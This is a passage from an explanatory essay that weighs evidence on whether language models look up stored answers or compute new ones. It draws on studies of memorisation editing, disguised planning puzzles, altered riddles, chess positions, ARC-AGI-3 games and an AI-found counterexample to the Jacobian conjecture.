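Weight editing gives broader evidence, because researchers can compare many abilities in one edited model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B using a method that was not given a list of the texts the model had memorised.

One study used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change in a particular direction. For a single memorised text, the curvature is high in a few directions, because small changes in those directions destroy the memory. These directions differ from text to text, so they looked almost flat when the researchers averaged the curvature over about 20 million tokens. Directions shared by many texts stayed curved. The researchers therefore expected that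 deleting the flattest directions would remove memorised text.

They broke each weight matrix into components, each of which links one pattern in the input to one direction in the output. They estimated a component's average curvature as:

*curvature = λ × μ*

Here μ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in ordinary text, and λ measures how much the loss depends on the output direction. In parts of three late feed-forward layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

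The model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% after it. For well-known historical quotations, the figure fell to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit did some general damage. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
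|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without the source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, including the correct products 80 and 160. It then set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260.

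Merullo and colleagues say that a model, at least one of this size, may store its sums as it stores quotations, or that exact calculation may require weights the model uses for little else. They add that flat directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure, and cite the helix as an example. Most text doesn't require addition, so even a fully general adder could look flat on average. The 28 neurons in Llama are a small, specialised part of this kind, though the two studies used different models.

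The results for facts are easier to interpret. The edited model could still answer questions when the source text was in the prompt, so it had mainly lost information from its weights, not the ability to understand a passage. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city. Common facts may share directions with much other text, or the model may have stored them more robustly.

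The researchers also edited an image-recognition network after training it with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Before the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of those pictures and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. As in *Reason to Rote*, the network could still work out the right answer after it had memorised a wrong one.

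### Two facts in a row

Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas and then its capital, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model relied partly on a direct association from Dallas to Austin, which worked alongside these two steps.

The researchers tested the longer path by suppressing parts of it. Without the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states, and without the features that prepare it to say a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a question about Oakland. Claude answered Sacramento, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A table keyed on the whole question would not be expected to return that answer, because the question had not changed.

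Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B without a substitute network. From 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer about Dallas, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other state capitals. Across 50 such questions, changing the activity of a single neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

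The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the real circuit is probably messier than the six groups suggest. But two teams using different methods on different models found the same intermediate step, and both could change the answer by changing that step. This is good evidence that the models join two stored facts during a single pass. It is also consistent with the trouble Wu and colleagues' model had combining facts, because a model that can join some familiar facts can't necessarily join every pair.

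### Why a stored fact has no steps to find

The model must still recall that Austin is the capital of Texas. In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain a similar lookup, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They narrowed the lookup down to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons, but couldn't work out how those layers find the answer.

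The researchers then argued that they should have expected this. In pure memorisation, knowing some answers, such as LeBron James's team, doesn't help anyone work out others, such as Donovan Mitchell's. An intermediate step is meaningful if it represents something that many inputs share and that bears on the answer, as "Texas" does for Dallas and Houston. In pure memorisation, the inputs have nothing useful in common, so there are no meaningful steps to find, and the only complete explanation is the list of athletes and their teams.

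Real facts seldom require pure memorisation. An athlete's name may hint at where they come from, and therefore at a likely sport. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, because adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to memorise "children". Researchers can hope to find the rule inside a model, but not a reason for each exception.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. If researchers have only a list of a neuron's activity, the model may have memorised the answers, or the researchers may not have found the rule yet. The team points out that such a list can describe any neuron on a finite set of inputs, just as a table can match any model on a prompt set. This includes neurons in networks that generalise, such as one that detects vertical edges in pictures. "Detects vertical edges" explains that neuron better than the list does,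 because it also predicts how the neuron will respond to new pictures.

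## How models fare when familiar tasks are altered

Researchers can't examine the internals of most commercial models, but anyone can alter a task that a model does well and test whether it still succeeds. Some alterations change the names, wording or numbers but keep the method of solution the same. A model that looks up exact matches should then fail, one that retrieves by resemblance should get gradually worse, and one that uses a general procedure should still succeed. Other alterations change a rule or a condition, so that the right answer is different. A model that retrieves by resemblance should then tend to give the answer to the original task. That mistake is stronger evidence of retrieval than a lower score, because a score can also fall if the altered task is harder.

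### A block puzzle in disguise

In the planning puzzle Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges towers of blocks. It has four actions, which *AlgoPilot* (2026) lists: it can pick up a block, unstack a block from another one, put a block down, or stack a block on another one. It can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top. Suppose that C stands on A, that B is beside them on the table, and that the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan has four steps:

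1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

Kambhampati's group uses a renamed version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the usual names with words such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". If "feast" means unstack, "succumb" means put down, "attack" means pick up and "overcome" means stack, the plan becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A on B". The prompt still states when each action is possible and what it changes, so it contains everything needed to find the plan.

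Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 puzzles with three to five blocks, both in plain form and disguised by replacing the familiar words with new ones. The best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain puzzles but only 0.8% of the disguised ones when the prompt contained no solved example. No ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised puzzles. GPT-4 still solved just 10% when the researchers told it what the new words meant, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't have been its only problem.

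Kambhampati's group then tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes a long hidden chain of thought before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The researchers made another disguise from random strings, in case the usual one had leaked into the training data, and the score fell to 37.3%. They had also changed the prompt format, so the new names may not explain all of the further drop. The group described o1 as an "approximate reasoner" rather than an approximate retriever.

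Small puzzles are a poor test of whether a model looks up its answers. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives about 250,000 pairs of start and goal, few enough for a large model to store a plan for each. Twenty blocks can form 2.4 × 10¹⁸ single towers, too many for any model to store. On 110 plain puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview solved 23.6%.

### Newer models and larger puzzles

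By 2026 the best models could solve far larger disguised puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They disguised the tasks by replacing every name with a random string. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

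| System | All plain tasks (of 360) | All disguised tasks | Plain Blocksworld (of 45) | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised tasks. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise than without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. A model that depended on the familiar words could not have done as well as Gemini did.

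Gemini could still have recognised the puzzles by their structure. In its written reasoning, it consistently named the original puzzle for four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, and never for the other four. The disguise lowered the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition were behind its success, the loss should have been larger on the kinds it didn't recognise.

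In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of moving every block to the table, then building the goal from the bottom up. This fits Chollet's view that models store programs, because the strategy is surely in the training text. Applying it to a new puzzle still takes computation, since the model has to track which blocks are free at each step. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning for the disguised tasks than for the plain ones.

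Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) removed the blocks altogether. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, they turned each puzzle into an abstract problem about changing the links in a network. Gemini 3 Pro solved plain puzzles with more than 100 blocks to put in place. It also solved large puzzles in the abstract form, but it started failing earlier, at around 90 blocks, and failed consistently after 150. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier failures may be partly because such network problems are much rarer in training text.

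An older model shows the gradual decline that retrieval by resemblance predicts. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in 40 Blocksworld puzzles and gave them to Qwen 2.5-72B. It solved 67.5% with no new names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three-quarters and 40% with all of them. The rise at the end is only one puzzle, too small a difference to be meaningful. But the overall decline may instead have occurred because a model writing out its steps is more likely to mix up names that have no meaning. The extra failures were all plans with badly formed or impossible actions, which either explanation could produce.

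### A new base and new numbers

A counterfactual task changes a rule that a model usually relies on. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked models to add in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. For 36 + 58, the last digits add to fourteen, which is one nine and five, so the solver writes 5 and carries 1. With the carried 1, the next column adds to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The answer is 105, whereas in base 10 it would be 94. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 10. Across a range of such tasks, models usually did worse on the counterfactual version but still had some success.

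This is evidence against a fully general method of addition, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 looked up its ordinary sums. The circle of ten steps that some models use gives the last digit only in base 10, so a model could calculate every ordinary sum with such circles and still fail in base 9.

Renumbering a problem is a milder change, because it leaves the rules alone. If Mia has 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 pencils, she has 39 left. The same method shows that if Omar has 7 boxes of 15 and gives away 28, he has 77 left. For GSM-Symbolic, a test published in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy tended to fall, and suggested that the models could not really reason.

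Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models and found much weaker evidence. A score on only 100 original questions can easily be several points too high or too low by chance. Once they allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Controlling for number size removed the effect in four of the eight models.

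The rest of the effect seems to have had several causes. Microsoft's Phi-2 showed no drop in accuracy when it wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so its errors seem to have come from the arithmetic and not the method. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. All the models they tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent, so the result doesn't carry over to the leading models of 2025 and 2026. But it does mean that GSM-Symbolic was never strong evidence that language models in general look up their answers.

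### Riddles without the trick

Altered riddles give better evidence of retrieval, because they show which wrong answer a model gives. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the ending so that he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. They wrote 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 100 people.

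| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The altered riddles were easier for people, so the models' drop in accuracy can't be due to harder questions. About 91% of the models' mistakes on them came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. If a model had memorised a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. A general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores, so this pattern is strong evidence that models of 2026 sometimes retrieve an answer by resemblance.

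The comparison with people is not entirely fair to the models. The researchers discarded eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle, but many of the riddles were evidently in the models' training data. People who know the horse's name might also give it without noticing the new ending. The models also had to answer without extended thinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 91% of all the riddles right and usually took the altered ones literally, so a model can avoid the mistake without a long chain of thought.

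More thinking doesn't always help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never grows. An ordinary model gave the right answer. A reasoning model treated the condition as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary and went back to the familiar growing sequence. This is a single example, but it shows that a chain of thought can lead a model back to a stored solution after it has read the new condition.

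Some altered riddles also have more than one reasonable answer. Fascendini and colleagues accepted alternative answers that made logical sense, and *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) rewrote its altered puzzles repeatedly until each had a single clear answer. A study that does neither may count a sensible answer as a failure.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess allows researchers to change how familiar a task is without changing any of its rules. This makes it a good test of Cunningham's prediction that rarity matters more for models than for people. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions of three kinds:

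- **Familiar:** positions that occur in at least 1,000 games in a database of master games.
- **Intermediate:** positions reached by ten random moves on each side, none of which occur in the database.
- **Unfamiliar:** positions with pieces on random squares, many of which could hardly arise in a real game.

They scored each move with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person, and counted how often the models made illegal moves. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves when each model gave a move as its starting and ending squares.

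| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 (2025), minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings, making illegal moves in 72% and 51.6% of the unfamiliar positions, respectively. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. Without extra reasoning, even the legal moves that the GPT models chose in unfamiliar positions were no better than random ones.

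Unfamiliar positions were also harder because the player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the threat, so most otherwise legal moves become illegal. Positions with the player in check produced between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on unfamiliar boards. Excluding them reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate, for example, still rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones.

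In 40% of the unfamiliar positions, Claude ran out of its 1,024 tokens after it started to reason in ordinary text, although the prompt had asked for only a move and a short justification in a fixed format. Without these answers, its rate of illegal moves falls from 72% to 54.3%.

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss of position by 65% in unfamiliar positions and 77% in familiar ones. The researchers suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation, because each thousand tokens brought a much smaller improvement in unfamiliar positions. But GPT-5 also wrote about five times as many tokens there, which lowers the improvement per token. When GPT-5 was not in check, moderate reasoning reduced its rate of illegal moves in unfamiliar positions to 0.9%. It therefore looks more like a model that applies the rules, slowly and with occasional mistakes, than one that can only recall familiar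 boards.

GPT-5's choice of moves still depended heavily on familiarity. With moderate reasoning, it lost the equivalent of about a tenth of a pawn per move in familiar positions and about three pawns per move in unfamiliar ones. People might also choose worse moves on random boards, but Pleiss and colleagues did not test people. They also found that progress between generations had slowed: the average loss in unfamiliar positions fell by only 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. That comparison uses minimal reasoning, so it leaves out the additional reasoning that helped GPT-5 most.

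### New grammars and long solutions

A test can also supply rules that no model has seen. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (July 2026), gave models a randomly generated grammar and asked whether it could produce a particular string. Suppose S consists of A followed by B, B consists of A followed by C, A is "t1" and C is "t2". S can then produce "t1 t1 t2" but not "t2 t1 t1". The grammars in the test had up to 500 two-part rules like those for S and B, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. So many grammars are possible that a model is extremely unlikely to have seen any of the test's grammars in training.

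OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4% and GPT-4.1 mini 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Several smaller models did no better than chance. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, which a table of stored answers could not explain. With the largest grammars, all the models fell to about chance.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. With a standard method, doubling the length of the string requires about eight times as much work. But as the strings got longer, the models' chains of thought soon peaked at roughly 10% of the permitted tokens and then got shorter. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. According to GPT-5, the models followed the rules for short strings and mostly guessed for longer ones. OpenAI does not show o3's full reasoning, so the claim that it also starts guessing rests only on its token counts. All the tested models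 date from early 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

The models in this test had plenty of room to write, but in other tests researchers have disagreed about whether a model failed because it could not reason or because the answer was too long. The best-known dispute concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. For *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

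*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models had failed because they had to write out every move. In preliminary tests, its authors instead asked models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Several models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

Neither side's evidence settles the matter. The Apple researchers found that with eight disks the first mistake typically came at about move 40, long before any model ran out of space, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. But the program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. Failure on the long version doesn't show that a model lacks the method either, because a small, constant rate of error could cause the sudden collapse. A model that gets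 each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake in about 73% of attempts, but 255 moves in only about 8%.

Newer models can carry out much longer solutions. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator-scheduling task. This shows that the limits of mid-2025 were not permanent, though a single plan doesn't show how reliable the model is.

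### When the test is in the training data

When test questions appear in a model's training data, recall can look like better reasoning. Researchers had reported that some Qwen models got better at mathematics after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or wrong. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues showed that a Qwen model could complete many of the questions in a popular mathematics test from their opening words, which suggests that the questions had been in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. At least some of the reported gains therefore seem to have come from better recall of leaked questions.

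Altered tests were meant to avoid questions that models had seen in training, but they can end up in training data too. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) generated 9,132 Blocksworld puzzles and used 70% of them to train models. A public collection of task generators now includes GSM-Symbolic, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses it in work on training methods. Developers can now generate any number of renumbered problems.

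A model can't memorise the answers to large new puzzles through such practice, because there are far too many of them. It can, however, learn a method or learn to ignore strange names. The success of recent models on disguised puzzles is therefore good evidence that they apply a procedure to new cases, but much weaker evidence that they devised the procedure. Gemini's results on the four kinds of puzzle it never named add only a little evidence that it did so, since a model may use a familiar method without mentioning it in its written reasoning. To test whether a model can devise a method, researchers need problems whose answers and methods are both absent from the training data.

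## Puzzles and open problems with no stored answer

The answers to secret puzzles and open questions in mathematics can't have been in a model's training data, because they were either kept private or not yet known. Success on them counts against the view that models only return stored answers, though a model may still have learned its method in training.

### Games without instructions

Each puzzle in the first two versions of Chollet's ARC-AGI test shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The rule might be that every enclosed area turns yellow. The organisers report top scores only on puzzles they haven't published, to reduce the risk that models have seen them in training. Chollet and colleagues also tried ARC-AGI-2 on members of the public to check that it needs no special training, and at least two people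 solved each task.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses games instead. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions at each step. The player gets no explanation of what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win, and has to find out by acting and watching what changes. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the median for people who finished the level.

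The standard setup lets a model keep only its own notes between moves. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
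| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The scores come from Zeng and colleagues, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Results* pages, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. An earlier figure for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup was 79%.

The launch score makes the models look worse than they were. The forum commenter momom2 points out that the scoring rule penalises extra actions quadratically, so a model that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. Harder levels also count for more. A score of 0.51% therefore doesn't mean the model finished only one level in 200, and the later rise partly reflects models using fewer actions.

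The gap between the two setups is better evidence on whether answers are looked up or computed. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one, with the same weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar but smaller effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its weights. They had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They also reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the gain.

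The models needed information they could only get by playing. If their success had depended mainly on whether they had stored something close to the game during training, better record-keeping should have made little difference.

### What practice can supply

ARC Prize attributes GPT-6 Astra's results to the model's ability to turn an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules. The model invented a shorthand for each game. In one, "retract10 to2" meant shortening a particular coloured mechanism to length 2. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize had explained Claude Opus 5's jump in July in similar terms. The article mentions that the model translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

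A language model can combine stored knowledge with what it learns during a task. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code while it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver, then added rules for combat, then a model of the patrols, and finally a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. It may well have known how to write a maze solver already, since that is a standard programming exercise, but it could learn how these patrols moved only by watching them.

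ARC Prize's post doesn't discuss how much OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. There are signs that earlier models had been trained on the grid puzzles. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize noted that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC assigns to the numbers in its grids, although the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC.

Practice of this kind can help a lot. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only ARC puzzles. The training data included the test puzzles' worked examples but not their answers, and the model solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public test. Vakde notes that each puzzle has a different rule, but that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the test. The same approach solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

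Competitors in 2026 went much further. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, though one selected entry used weights from reinforcement learning on the system's own earlier runs.

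Practice can teach a model to explore before committing itself, to look for a goal and to expect certain kinds of rule, but it can't teach the particular rules of a game that only the organisers have seen. The ARC results are therefore strong evidence that models work out new rules from what they observe. They are only weak evidence about where models learned to do this.

### Ten problems that were not open

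Unlike a secret puzzle, whose designers know the answer, an open problem in mathematics is supposed to have no known answer, but a list of open problems can be wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the announcement after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers.

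This was useful work, since some of the papers were old and obscure, but it was retrieval. The model used a search tool rather than its weights, so the work is no evidence that a prompt fetches answers stored in training. It does show why an answer that looks new needs checking. Few people had looked hard at some of the hundreds of problems Erdős posed, so an existing solution could easily go unnoticed.

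A solution is much less likely to have been overlooked if many specialists have worked on the problem for decades, especially if they would recognise the answer on sight. Both were true of the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample the next day with the proof checker Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

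Cook (2026) reports in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that, a couple of days after the discovery, he asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that the question was mistaken, because nobody had found one. Cook doesn't specify which Claude model he used, so it may not have been Fable 5. Still, training text from before July 2026 would support that answer. A model that only retrieved what people had written about the conjecture would have told Alpöge that it was open.

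Other results of 2026 also concern problems so well known that an earlier solution would have been noticed. IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* mentions one of them, Erdős's unit distance problem, alongside the Jacobian result. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how fast this number can grow as points are added. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns whether loops can cover every link of a network exactly twice. In November Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

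### Three points with one destination

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to show what the model had to find. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to a point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) can easily be reversed by subtracting y² from the first coordinate.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches a tiny region around a point. If it isn't zero, the map can be reversed near that point, so different points close to it go to different places. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map can be reversed as a whole if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Squaring can't be reversed as a whole, because it sends both 3 and −3 to 9, but it isn't a counterexample because its slope, 2x, varies and is zero at 0.

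With u standing for 1 + xy, Fable's map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

*u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)*

*y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*

*2x − 3x²y − x³z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the second of these points, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

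Such a map is easy to check but very hard to find by chance. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must be zero. Each of the map's three coordinates is a polynomial of degree seven in three variables, which has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the example.

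Mathematicians have since explained the map with familiar algebra. Tao's version starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three such products, because any of its three factors can be the linear one, so the map can't be reversed as a whole. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor, so the map can be reversed locally.

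The dimensions still don't match, because each pair of polynomials has five coefficients and the counterexample needs three variables. Tao fixes the scale of the two factors and then takes a three-dimensional slice which, if chosen correctly, is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this equivalence a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it, though the calculation reproduces Fable's map exactly after a simple change of variables. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen take a different approach, which explains which terms appear but not their coefficients.

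The ingredients were in textbooks, but nobody had combined them in this way. That doesn't explain how Fable found the map. In July, SonOfLilit complained in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* that Anthropic had not published Fable's chain of thought. Tao worked out his explanation afterwards, when he already knew the answer. Fable may have started from products of polynomials, or tried many maps with a symmetry that would leave far fewer coefficients to adjust than Tao's count assumes. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

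### Stored methods and long searches

Someone who thinks language models look up their answers can accept that the answer was new but argue that the model found it by retrieving known techniques, combining them in many ways and keeping whatever passed a check.

Checking can make up for a great deal of bad guessing. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, then:

*chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

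If a model solves a problem once per thousand attempts on average, 5,000 independent attempts will include a success more than 99% of the time. Making many attempts works well in mathematics, where a proof checker or a short calculation can identify a correct one, and in ARC-AGI-3, where the model can test a guessed rule with its next move.

Stored parts and search can solve new puzzles without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that searches for combinations of hand-written pattern-matchers that describe a puzzle's examples as briefly as possible. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Those puzzles were available while Case and Danger were writing the pattern-matchers, so the score on hidden ones might be lower.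 But anyone can read the code and confirm that it computes its solutions instead of storing them.

It is plausible that models get new results by combining known methods, but much less plausible that this amounts to lookup. Suppose a proof needs five steps in the right order, and each step uses one of 100 known methods. There are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible sequences. A model that stores only the 100 methods still has to search for the right sequence. Memoisation avoids repeating earlier work, but nobody has done this search before.

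The search can't be blind either. One success per thousand attempts is a generous estimate, and a randomly chosen polynomial map of degree seven would have practically no chance of being a counterexample. Whatever proposed the Jacobian counterexample must have been good at guessing which combinations were worth trying. A defender of the lookup view might say that the model recognised promising steps because they resembled steps in its training data. Retrieval would then be one part of a longer computation.

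One version of the reply does make the risky prediction that models should fail whenever a problem needs a method that isn't a short combination of methods in the training data. This is hard to test for the same reason Cunningham's theory is, because researchers would need to identify the methods a model has learned without relying on which problems it solves.

### When the method is missing too

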